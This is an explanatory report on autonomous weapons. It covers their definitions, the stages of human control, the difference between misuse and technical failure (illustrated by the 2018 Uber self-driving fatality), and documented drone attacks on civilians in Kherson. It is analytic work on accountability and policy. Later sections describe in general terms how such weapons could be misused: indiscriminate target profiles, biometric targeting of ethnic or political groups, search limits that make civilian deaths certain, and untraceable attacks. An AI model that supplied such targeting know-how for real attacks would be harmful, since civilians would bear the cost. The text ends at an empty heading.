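# Human misuse and technical unpredictability as sources of harm from autonomous weapons

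## What is an autonomous weapon, and at what points can its use go wrong?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. Examples include the radar-guided guns that have defended warships against missiles for decades and, more recently, drones that use image-recognition software to search for vehicles.

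These weapons can harm the wrong people in two ways. Someone may misuse the weapon, for instance by sending it into a street full of civilians. Or the weapon may do something nobody intended, such as strike a bus that its software misidentified as a tank. The two often overlap, because people make choices at every stage of a weapon's life, and a poor design choice may only become apparent in a strike years later.

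### Definitions

Governments came closest to a shared definition on 4 September 2026, when a Group of Governmental Experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report by consensus. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the international lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, sets out the report's key paragraph. The paragraph describes a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator, resulting in loss of life.

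The word "capable" is important here. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the closing talks, the group's chair explained that what matters is what a system is able to do, not its purpose or primary function. The chair also distinguished between two similar situations. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular enemy formation themselves, they have determined the group of targets. If they have named only a class of target, and the system determines which members to attack, the system falls within the characterisation.

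Sari doubts that the paragraph settles which components count as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery did not need. The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair said the meaning had not changed. Sari replies that in a network of sensors and launchers, the combination that finds and strikes a target may differ from one attack to the next, so a sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute.

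No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, said so before the Geneva text existed, and the text has only partly changed that. According to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries support it. But the chair called it a "working characterization", and Türkiye stated for the record that it is descriptive and leaves later understandings open. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has its own definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention and does not mention death. A munition that only ever destroys unmanned radars is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC definition,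 but whether the Geneva wording covers it depends on whether it could kill.

The ICRC also explains that such a weapon's sensors measure heat, light, shape, movement or radio signals, and its software compares the readings with a target profile. The profile is the set of sensor signs that the weapon treats as a target, such as the outline or radar return of a type of military vehicle. If the readings match, the weapon attacks. This does not require artificial intelligence, since even a landmine has a target profile, which is enough weight on the fuse.

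### Where the human stands

Writers often sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of finding and striking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only after a person has approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes by itself while a person watches and can call it off. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the strike or can stop it. Only the second and third kinds are autonomous. A supervised missile-defence gun is an example of the second, and a mine is an example of the third.

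The three phrases fit some weapons badly. A homing missile needs no approval after launch, but a person chose the ship it is chasing. The US Department of Defense calls such a weapon "semi-autonomous". Its directive on autonomy, quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), defines the term as a weapon meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Supervision is also more useful in some cases than in others. A person watching a gun that fires at incoming missiles may have only a few seconds to object.

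A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to strike. It is not an autonomous weapon, even when it relies on more advanced artificial intelligence than any weapon does. The ICRC's test is whether a human makes the decision. The same recognition software could add a target to a list at a headquarters or start an attack from a drone. Sari points out that the difference has legal effects, since an autonomous weapon applies force itself and so comes under the rules on weapons. The distinction matters less, though, if the officer reading the list approves every entry without looking into it.

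### Systems in service

The best-known autonomous weapon is probably the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980 and more than twenty other states have since adopted. Once switched to automatic mode, it searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, without input from an operator. Sari lists it alongside the Dutch Goalkeeper and the German MANTIS, which also defend against incoming fire, and the Israeli Harpy and Harop, loitering munitions that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defensive systems, including mines, are the most common weapons with autonomous functions.

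Older air defences act fast, but they have caused less concern than one might expect, mainly because of how armed forces use them. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that the user is on the spot and that the target profile, a projectile in the sky, is fixed and simple. The ICRC adds that militaries mostly keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and aim them at objects that are military by nature, and that a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC (2026) now sees armed forces loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and what they target.

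Drones with onboard target recognition, which Ukrainian and Russian forces fielded in 2025 and 2026, are part of this shift. Commonly, the pilot picks a target on a video screen and the software tracks it for the last part of the flight, when jamming may have cut the radio link. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone is not an autonomous weapon if it only locks on to a target that someone has already chosen, but it is if the pilot sends it to search an area and strike whatever resembles a tank. Some drones could do either, and since the Geneva wording is based on capability, such a drone would seem to qualify even when a pilot chooses every target.

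### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. These duties fall on people because a machine cannot owe a duty. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or at fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful.

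### One use, from design to review

Suppose an army wants a drone that will search a stretch of front for enemy tanks and attack them by itself. Real weapons go through the same stages as this hypothetical drone. The ICRC argues that such a drone does not make decisions, because a human always decides to launch the attack and the machine performs technical tasks. "The machine decides" is best read as shorthand for the weapon acting on a calculation whose result nobody has checked.

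People make all the decisions at the design stage. Engineers choose the sensors, the software, the warhead and whether the drone will have a radio link through which someone can abort an attack. According to the ICRC, the weapon's later performance depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor detects what the profile calls for, the software triggers the strike reliably, and the munition hits what the system selected. If the camera cannot tell a tank from a combine harvester at two kilometres, a careful operator cannot make it do so.

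Training data comes next, though only for weapons that use machine learning; programmers wrote the rules of most older air defences by hand. For the tank-hunting drone, people collect and label thousands of pictures, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the software until its answers match the labels. Those numbers determine which features of a picture count as signs of a tank. Nobody writes the features down, and the engineers may be unable to work out afterwards what they are. This is the earliest stage at which something is decided by the training process rather than by people. If the pictures include many tanks in summer fields but few tractors in snow, the software may learn a rule that fails in winter.

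Testing should catch such a fault. People choose the test conditions and the acceptable error rate, but the results depend on the machine. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group's final report has since replaced, called for realistic simulations of the places where the weapon would operate. But no test range fully reproduces a war. The ICRC observes that an enemy will try to hack, deceive or obstruct the weapon, and that the weapon may interact with other systems in unforeseen ways. It concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

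Procurement determines much of what an operator will later be able to do. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in a note for an event that UNODA lists, describes it as the phase when officials carry out legal reviews and specify how humans and the machine will interact. The machine makes no decisions at this stage, but the buyers may accept a drone without an abort link because it is cheaper, or buy one that its makers tested in desert and send it to a wooded, populated front.

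Sari describes a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets. A person gives the system a target profile, which specifies the category to look for, and the system finds members of that category. Target selection is therefore partly human even in a fully autonomous weapon. A profile describes how something looks to a sensor, but whether it is a lawful target often depends on what it is doing. A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a lorry is one only while it serves a military purpose, which no camera can reliably detect. The problem is greater with people. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender, whose movements may look to a sensor much like those of a soldier about to fire. An operator who sets the profile to "any vehicle" has made a choice with foreseeable victims, even if the software works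 perfectly.

Operators also set limits on the area and the time. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts the means of human control into three groups. People can restrict the weapon itself, by limiting its types of target, area and duration and by including a way to switch it off. They can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out, and they can supervise the weapon and step in. For the drone, a commander might allow forty minutes over four square kilometres of empty farmland and no more than two strikes. The drone only checks its position, the time and the number of strikes against those limits. Every extra hour or kilometre adds situations that the commander has to foresee, such as a column of refugees on a road that was empty at noon.

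Activation is the last point at which a person definitely controls the decision. Boulanin and colleagues stress that the user does not then know the specific target, or when and where the weapon will strike. Lawyers disagree about what this requires of the user. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, so the commander must judge in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period. Sari argues that this cannot be done in full, because the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under attack, and until the drone has found one there is nothing to verify. Proportionality must also be assessed later, because it applies only once the target is known to be military. For a short search over empty fields, the two views lead to much the same conduct. But for a long search in an area with both civilian and military objects, the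 launch would be unlawful on the ICRC's view, while on Sari's some of the verification would remain to be done after launch, by a supervisor if there is one and otherwise by the machine.

Software makes more of the decisions during the engagement than at any other stage. The drone's camera picks up a shape, the software calculates how closely it matches the target profile, and the drone attacks if the score passes a threshold that engineers set months before. A supervisor can still call off the attack, but only with a working link, a clear picture and enough time to act. A wrong match may result from the training pictures, an enemy's decoy, or an operator's decision to send the drone somewhere it was never fit to go, and the wreckage will look the same in each case.

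People take over again at the review stage. They establish what the weapon hit, report any unlawful harm, and decide whether to change the software or ground the fleet. They can use the weapon's recordings if it kept any that survived the explosion. The December 2025 draft would have required states to maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, and it recommended a new review whenever a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Skipping the review stage is more dangerous with an autonomous weapon than with a rifle, because every drone running the same software has the same fault.

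## What separates misuse from unpredictability?

The main difference is what the user meant to happen. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". They exclude accidents and incompetent use, and admit that what counts as harmful is a political question. Their definition is too broad for weapons, which are made to cause harm. A soldier who launches a drone at an enemy tank intends a harmful outcome but may be acting lawfully. Misuse of a weapon is better defined as use for an unlawful or plainly wrongful end, where the user meant the harm or knowingly accepted it.

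Technical unpredictability is the degree to which the people responsible for a weapon cannot foresee what it will do in the conditions where they use it. It is a property of a weapon in a particular setting, whereas misuse is an act. A weapon can be unpredictable for years without hurting anyone. Misuse and unpredictability can also occur together, as when a commander misuses an unpredictable weapon.

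### Failure and accident

When unpredictability leads to harm, the result is usually called a "failure" or an "accident". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines both terms in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). A failure is a loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. An accident is a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or that does harm at a time or place nobody intended.

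UNIDIR took its definition of failure from a 2012 US directive. The directive's replacement, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), barely changes the wording. Both versions list human error, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) among the causes, along with malfunctions and coding errors. If an operator types in the wrong coordinates and the weapon destroys a school, UNIDIR's definitions therefore make that a failure and an accident, even though every component worked.

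Whether anyone intended the harm is a separate question from whether it began with a person or a machine. Misuse is intended harm that begins with a person, and a software fault causes unintended harm that begins with a machine. A careless operator causes unintended harm that begins with a person, so carelessness fits neither description.

### Two substitution tests

One way to classify an incident is to ask two questions. Would a lawful and careful operator have prevented the harm with the same machine? Would a machine that behaved exactly as expected have prevented it with the same operator? "Operator" here means everyone who sets up, activates or supervises the weapon, including the commander who orders its use. The tank-hunting drone from the earlier example can illustrate the four possible combinations of answers.

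Suppose a commander who wants to punish a village sets a drone's target profile to "any vehicle" and sends it over the market, where it hits a minibus. Only a better operator would have prevented the harm, because the drone followed its settings and a more predictable one would have hit the minibus too.

In another case, only a more predictable machine would have prevented the harm. A commander picks four square kilometres of farmland, checks that the area is empty and launches a drone in weather in which its makers had tested it. Any careful commander would have launched under these conditions. A software error causes the drone to miscalculate its position, and it crosses the boundary and hits a tractor in the next valley before the supervisor can react.

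Sometimes misuse and unpredictability both contribute to a harm, and removing either would have prevented it. Suppose a drone mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, an error its test results gave no reason to expect. Its supervisor has a working link and twenty seconds to abort the attack, but is reading messages on a phone.

Finally, perhaps neither would have prevented the harm. For example, the drone might destroy an enemy tank as planned, in a field that looks empty, and the blast might kill a family hiding in a cellar that nobody could have known about.

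If replacing either the commander or the drone would not have prevented the harm, there may have been two causes, each enough by itself. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Suppose a commander aims a drone at a column of refugees, but a navigation fault would have carried it to the same road from any lawful mission nearby. The drone would still reach the refugees if only one of the two were replaced. Investigators should check whether replacing both would have prevented the harm before they conclude that nobody could have.

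The machine test also depends on whose expectations count. If the manual includes a warning that the software mistakes one lorry in twenty for a tank in snow, an informed user should expect some wrong strikes in those conditions. The warning gives the operator a reason not to launch, which shifts the case towards operator error even though the drone is unchanged.

The operator test is open to abuse because, in hindsight, one can nearly always imagine an operator careful enough to have prevented the harm. UNIDIR warns that designers and operators could become "designated scapegoats" for systems they cannot reasonably understand. For the test to be fair, the imagined operator should have only the information and time that the real one had.

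### Cases in between

A reckless operator knows of a serious risk of unlawful harm and goes ahead without good reason. A commander who sends the drone down a road that refugees use every day, hoping that none are there that afternoon, is reckless. A commander who knows they are there and launches anyway, for a target that could not justify their deaths, is misusing the weapon. A negligent operator fails to see a risk they should have seen, perhaps because they did not read the bulletin about snow.

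The substitution tests cannot distinguish between these people, because a careful operator would have prevented the harm in each case, as with the commander who attacked the market. The operators differ in what they knew and wanted, and the law grades fault by those facts. Investigators have to learn them from orders, messages and training records.

Armed forces also accept some risk openly. The 2023 US directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. It does not require the lowest possible risk, which would mean never attacking. An army that fields a drone with a known error rate has accepted some wrong strikes in advance. Accepting them is not reckless in itself, since every weapon sometimes misses, but the army needs a good reason for the level of risk it chose.

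Harm from using a weapon outside its tested conditions can count as misuse or unpredictability, depending on what the operator and the makers knew. An operator who ignores a clear limit in the manual is reckless. If the makers never disclosed that they had tested only in the desert, even a careful operator may have had no warning, and the problem lies with the machine and the people who supplied it. Conditions may also change after launch. UNIDIR gives the example of a weapon that is allowed to attack any unidentified moving vehicle at first, but not once an ambulance or a bus full of civilians appears. Whether a careful operator would have prevented a strike on the bus depends on whether its arrival was foreseeable and whether anyone could still call the weapon back.

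Enemy interference is harder to classify because it adds a third party. Suppose the enemy transmits false position signals that lead the drone to strike a hospital. Only the enemy intends the harm. A drone that resisted the signals would have spared the hospital, but a careful operator would have prevented the strike only if there was reason to suspect spoofing in the area. A hacker who takes over the controls and chooses a new target has in effect become the operator, and is misusing a weapon that works properly. That strike is misuse by the hacker, but an accident from the point of view of the army that launched the drone.

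### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object more broadly to dividing harm into misuse and accidents. They argue that both categories tend to draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, whether that is a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in an unintended way. Policy then focuses on the same step, for example by punishing the user, although the chain is often much longer and offers more chances to intervene. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

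In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

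Nine months after that essay, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport crashes, issued findings that add detail to the essay's account of the causes and partly correct it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of its operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

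The vision problem was also real. The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but labelled her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, and after that the car would brake hard only if doing so could avoid the collision altogether. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's emergency braking during tests. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, had looked up less than a second before the alert.

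Under the substitution tests, either change would probably have saved Herzberg. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports the board's view that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react, and a car that recognised pedestrians anywhere on the road could have slowed down. But the machine test fits awkwardly, because engineers had programmed the car to hold back from braking, and in that respect it behaved as they expected. The harm came partly from a design decision, which neither test covers. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

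The tests still explain a single event, while what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the structural perspective helps explain why such events are likely. An attentive operator might have saved Herzberg, but the next distracted operator would have been in a car with the same one-second pause. Uber later addressed several causes of the crash. It changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changed and to brake to soften an unavoidable crash, and it put two operators in each car.

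### Competition as a cause

For weapons, the most important structural pressure is probably competition between armed forces. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A national regulator can relieve competitive pressure on carmakers by holding them all to the same rules, but there is no authority above states to do this for armies.

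The pressure also affects individual missions. UNIDIR observes that safety is always one of several competing aims. A commander may prefer radio silence, which preserves surprise, to a link that would let an operator shut the weapon down.

In January 2026, a strategy memorandum from the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, made speed an explicit priority. It describes military AI as a race and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a system does what people want. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. In a speech reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said the department now treats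 such barriers as operational risks.

The memorandum covers office software as well as weapons, so it does not show that any particular weapon has had less testing. Its reasoning has some basis, since soldiers can also die because their side fielded a weapon too late. But if an army cut a drone's testing short to keep up with a rival and the drone later hit a bus, the substitution tests would identify the machine, and perhaps the operator, as the source of the harm, but not the official who cut the testing.

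### Does "accident" hide negligence?

Another dispute is over the words themselves. Krueger (2023) criticizes both terms in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum. The post is about "x-risk", the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, but its argument applies to weapons too. Krueger objects that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable when it was an obvious risk that people failed to take seriously, and so excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain who got exactly what they wanted. Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and willing to trade some risk for a large personal benefit, which makes them neither innocent nor villainous.

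Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that when a product fails, the word "accident" often implies that someone is to blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. To Shah, the word "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people would then think developers only had to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that make them less cautious. Olivier Coutu, taking Krueger's side, pointed out that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests nobody was at fault. Steven Byrnes replied that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

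Both usages of "accident" are common, so the argument over its connotations is unlikely to be settled. UNIDIR's definition avoids that argument if writers use it consistently, because it counts any unintended harm as an accident, whoever was to blame. Krueger argued more convincingly, and Byrnes agreed, that accident and misuse should not be the only two categories. For example, a general who fields a drone after reading that it performed poorly in tests has not necessarily misused it, but any unintended harm it causes is not simply bad luck.

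### What the distinction is useful for

Intended and unintended harm still differ in ways that matter for prevention, including how foreseeable they are. People who misuse a weapon know roughly what it will do, even if nobody else sees the attack coming. Nobody knows when a technical fault will next cause a wrong strike, but testers may know how often to expect one as long as the weapon stays in the conditions they tested. They can't use weapon tests to estimate how likely a commander is to order a massacre.

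Deterrence works only on people. Anderljung and Hazell include sanctions against perpetrators among the measures that discourage misuse. The threat of punishment may also lead a careless operator to read the manual or a manufacturer to test for longer, but it does not affect a navigation error already in the software.

People who intend harm also adapt to countermeasures. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. A militia might similarly remove the boundary from a captured drone's software. A coding error stays the same until engineers correct it, though the correction may introduce another. Spoofing resembles misuse because the enemy will study each fix. Tests can therefore estimate fairly well how often a drone confuses tractors with tanks, but much less well how often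 it will do so when someone is trying to fool it.

The distinction is most useful for choosing remedies. In the Alignment Forum discussion, a commenter called zeshen used guns as an example. Safety protocols can help prevent someone from mistaking a real gun for a prop, while preventing school shootings takes laws and security, and reducing the use of guns in war takes better relations between states. Krueger replied that AI is "highly non-analogous with guns". That is fair for the systems Krueger had in mind, but less so for an armed drone. Better testing would correct a drone's navigation error but would not deter a commander from attacking a market, as criminal trials might.

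The distinction is less useful for labelling a whole incident. Both "operator error" and "software failure" accurately describe the Tempe crash, and investigators who stopped at either label could have left the one-second pause in place.

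## How can people misuse an autonomous weapon that works as designed?

A weapon that works as designed follows its settings whether its user is defending a border or emptying a town of its people, so reliability doesn't prevent misuse. Autonomy also lets an attacker strike without a willing pilot for each drone, or the radio link that remotely piloted drones usually need and that the other side can jam or trace. How much this matters depends partly on how much harm people already do with remotely piloted weapons.

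### Kherson: misuse without autonomy

In July 2024, Russian drone units on the left bank of the Dnipro River began systematically attacking civilians on the opposite bank, in and around the Ukrainian-held city of Kherson. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, investigated the attacks and published its findings in *They are hunting us* (2025). Its investigators interviewed 91 people from the affected areas, examined more than 300 public videos of attacks and over 600 Telegram posts, and established where 124 of the videos were filmed. They also identified and interviewed victims who appear in the videos, and collected death certificates and medical reports.

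Most of the drones were commercial models that soldiers had modified to drop explosives. A pilot watched through the drone's camera, chose a target and released the charge. Some pilots waited to strike a car until it stopped and its passengers opened the doors. Pilots also struck buses, ambulances and people walking or cycling, mostly in daylight. Ukraine's prosecutor general counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

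The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. It also found that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity, because the attacks were widespread, systematic and part of an organised policy. It found that the attacks were mainly intended to spread terror, which IHL forbids, and that publishing videos of the victims was the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity. It said only that Russia's conduct might amount to the crime of forcibly transferring the population.

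Five months later, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) went further and concluded that Russia had committed forcible transfer. By then it had interviewed another 226 people and located 247 videos. The attacks extended over 300 kilometres and three regions, where local authorities counted more than 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024. These are investigators' findings, not court verdicts. Russia does not recognise the Commission and left 35 written requests unanswered. The Commission also looked into Russian allegations of drone attacks on civilians in occupied areas, but without access to the territory it could not reach a conclusion.

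None of this required autonomy. The October report calls the drones "remotely piloted", and every model the investigators documented let its operator watch and select targets through a camera. Drone attacks also became much more frequent with pilots in control. In August 2024, Kherson's governor counted about 3,300 in thirty days, or roughly 770 a week. *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the governor put the figure at up to 6,500 a week. The later figure is a peak, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the increase is large.

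UNITED24 Media's *Short-Range Drones Emerge as Deadliest Weapon for Civilians Near Frontlines, UN Says* (2026) reports that UN monitors named short-range drones the deadliest weapon for civilians near the front in spring 2026. That August, *Videos shows drone attacking vegetable vendor in Ukraine* (Dias, 2026) described footage that President Zelenskyy called a "human safari". Short-range drones caused 68 deaths and 380 injuries across the country in October 2026, according to the most recent monthly count in the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). In Kherson region, all weapons together killed 6 civilians and injured 105 that month, fewer than in previous months, perhaps partly because of a temporary local ceasefire.

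### Target profiles that cover civilians

Telegram channels linked to the Russian units published a map with about 45 square kilometres of the Kherson area coloured red. The Commission quotes one of the accompanying messages: "Any transport in the red zone is a legitimate target". Pilots carried out this instruction manually, but it specifies a class of target and an area to search, as the settings of an autonomous weapon do.

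Software could also carry out an indiscriminate attack, and it would not have to be very good, because a target profile is easier to program the more indiscriminate it is. A drone that attacks any vehicle does not have to distinguish a tank from a combine harvester, as a drone that hunts only tanks must.

Targeting an ethnic or political group is harder. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, an undated page on a campaign website, warns that weapons using facial recognition or other biometric data could select people by perceived age, gender, ethnicity or religious dress, and so make ethnic cleansing and genocide easier. A political group is probably easier to target than an ethnic one, because a government may have photographs of known opponents and could load them as a target list. Sensors can't reliably detect ethnicity, so a weapon would have to use something that only roughly matches it,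 such as clothing or the neighbourhood a person lives in.

According to the same page, facial recognition makes more errors with women and people of colour. High error rates should stop a law-abiding army from using a weapon that relies on it. But they might not deter someone who wants to terrorise a minority or drive it out, since hitting someone else in the minority's neighbourhood would serve that purpose nearly as well. Tests showing that a weapon is unfit for lawful use are therefore a poor guide to how useful it would be for persecution.

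Autonomy mainly increases the scale of misuse. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* points out that an army cannot do twice as much harm just by buying twice as many guns, because it also needs twice as many soldiers to fire them. It says that harm from autonomous drones would depend only on the number of drones, and that one person could activate hundreds or thousands. Autonomy does remove the need for pilots, but people still have to build, arm, charge, transport and launch a thousand drones. The page presents group targeting as a risk but gives no case of anyone using an autonomous weapon this way.

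### Limits that make civilian deaths certain

A commander can also misuse a weapon with a lawful target profile by letting it search too large an area for too long. Suppose tests have shown that a drone mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for a military one. If it patrols a back road where ten civilian lorries will pass, and each error is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A commander might be able to justify that risk for an important target. If a large group of the same drones searches a whole district and encounters 2,000 civilian lorries, the commander should expect about twenty wrong matches, and the chance of none is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion.

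The drones are equally accurate in both cases, and only the limits differ. A commander who has read the test results and launches the second mission knows that civilians will die, even without knowing which ones. Launching it is misuse if the military gain could not justify those deaths.

A commander can also order an indiscriminate attack with piloted drones or artillery, but a drone pilot can recognise a bus on screen and break off. An autonomous weapon can attack vehicles that nobody has seen, and the commander can later describe predictable civilian deaths as malfunctions. Investigators could test that explanation by comparing the error rate the commander knew about with the number of civilian vehicles likely to be in the area.

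Mines are autonomous weapons, and they are the oldest example of this kind of misuse. There is evidence of it in Kherson, where residents and local authorities told the Commission that drones had dropped mines in several localities and on the roads between them. A 71-year-old man lost part of a leg to one mine, and a local official lost her lower leg to another while helping to evacuate two men whom a drone had injured. People piloted the drones and used them to scatter the mines where civilians walk.

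The local ceasefire of October 2026 shows how weapons without time limits can keep causing casualties after attacks stop. During the ceasefire, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine documented no civilian casualties from attacks in Kherson region, but it continued to document casualties from mines. Mines already in place stayed dangerous even when pilots stopped attacking, whoever had laid them. A flying drone poses less of this problem because it runs out of power within minutes or hours, but one that can land, wait and take off again would be more like a mine.

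### Armed groups and criminals

*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* predicts that once major powers manufacture small autonomous drones, the weapons will soon reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. It argues that the drones need no costly or rare raw materials, are safe to transport and are hard to detect. A group could also build its own drones from parts instead of acquiring finished ones that leak from state arsenals.

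The drones used in Kherson are good evidence that the parts are obtainable. Those that investigators saw most often in the Telegram posts were civilian models made by the Chinese company DJI. According to the Commission, DJI had suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and forbidden its dealers to sell for combat, and China had since introduced export controls on some drones, but Russian units were still flying DJI models. The explosives in the later report include grenades, mortar rounds, rocket-propelled grenade ammunition and bottles of improvised incendiary liquid. An armed group in a war zone can usually find these. A criminal in a peaceful country can easily buy the drone but will have more trouble getting the explosive.

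Autonomy would have limited benefits for a group that already has piloted drones. The group could attack without training many pilots, and jamming the control link would no longer protect the target. But it would have to make recognition software work on a small aircraft, and a pilot with a camera already recognizes targets very well. Autonomy would help most when the target profile is simple, such as any person in a crowd, or when a small group wants to attack with more drones at once than it has pilots to fly.

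Small groups also have different aims from states. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of advanced AI by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that seizing power requires enough strength to overcome everyone else, so the actors to worry about are the strongest ones. Destruction takes much less strength if an attack is easier to carry out than to defend against. Amodei also writes that people with a strong wish to kill often lack the skill to use biological weapons, and that AI could supply it. Autonomous drones could do the same on a smaller scale by replacing a pilot's skill with software.

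It is therefore documented that a state's army has used modified commercial drones against civilians. The spread of autonomous weapons to terrorists and criminals is still only a forecast in these works, but it is plausible because it requires software rather than scarce materials.

### Attacks that are hard to trace

A piloted drone normally sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio, and a defender with the right equipment can jam the signals or use them to look for the pilot. Some piloted drones avoid radio by trailing a thin optical fibre, but the fibre leads back to the pilot. An autonomous drone can fly without either link, and the person who launched it may have left hours before it strikes.

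Radio signals played little part in identifying the attackers in Kherson, however. Residents saw and heard the drones coming from across the river, where Russian forces are based. Telegram channels posted footage that, according to the Commission, could only have come from the attacking drones, and named the military formations responsible. By October 2025, the Commission had identified individual operators, drone units and their commanders. The perpetrators wanted people to see the attacks because their purpose was to spread fear. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could use piloted drones and publish nothing.

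Autonomy would make more difference to proving intent. The Kherson footage shows that the pilots could see whom they were about to hit, and the investigators relied on this when they concluded that the attacks were deliberate. If an autonomous drone kills a cyclist, there may be no footage, and no operator may have seen the cyclist beforehand. Investigators would instead need the target profile, the limits on area and time, and any records of how the commander chose them. These could be stronger evidence than a video, since a profile of "any vehicle" comes close to a written admission of intent. But the army that launched the drone holds these records, and an army that ignores 35 letters from investigators is unlikely to hand them over.

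An untraceable attack by an autonomous drone is so far more a theoretical possibility than a documented one. Investigators might also struggle to recognise such an attack, because they could not easily distinguish it from an unattributed attack by a piloted drone.

### Repression without soldiers

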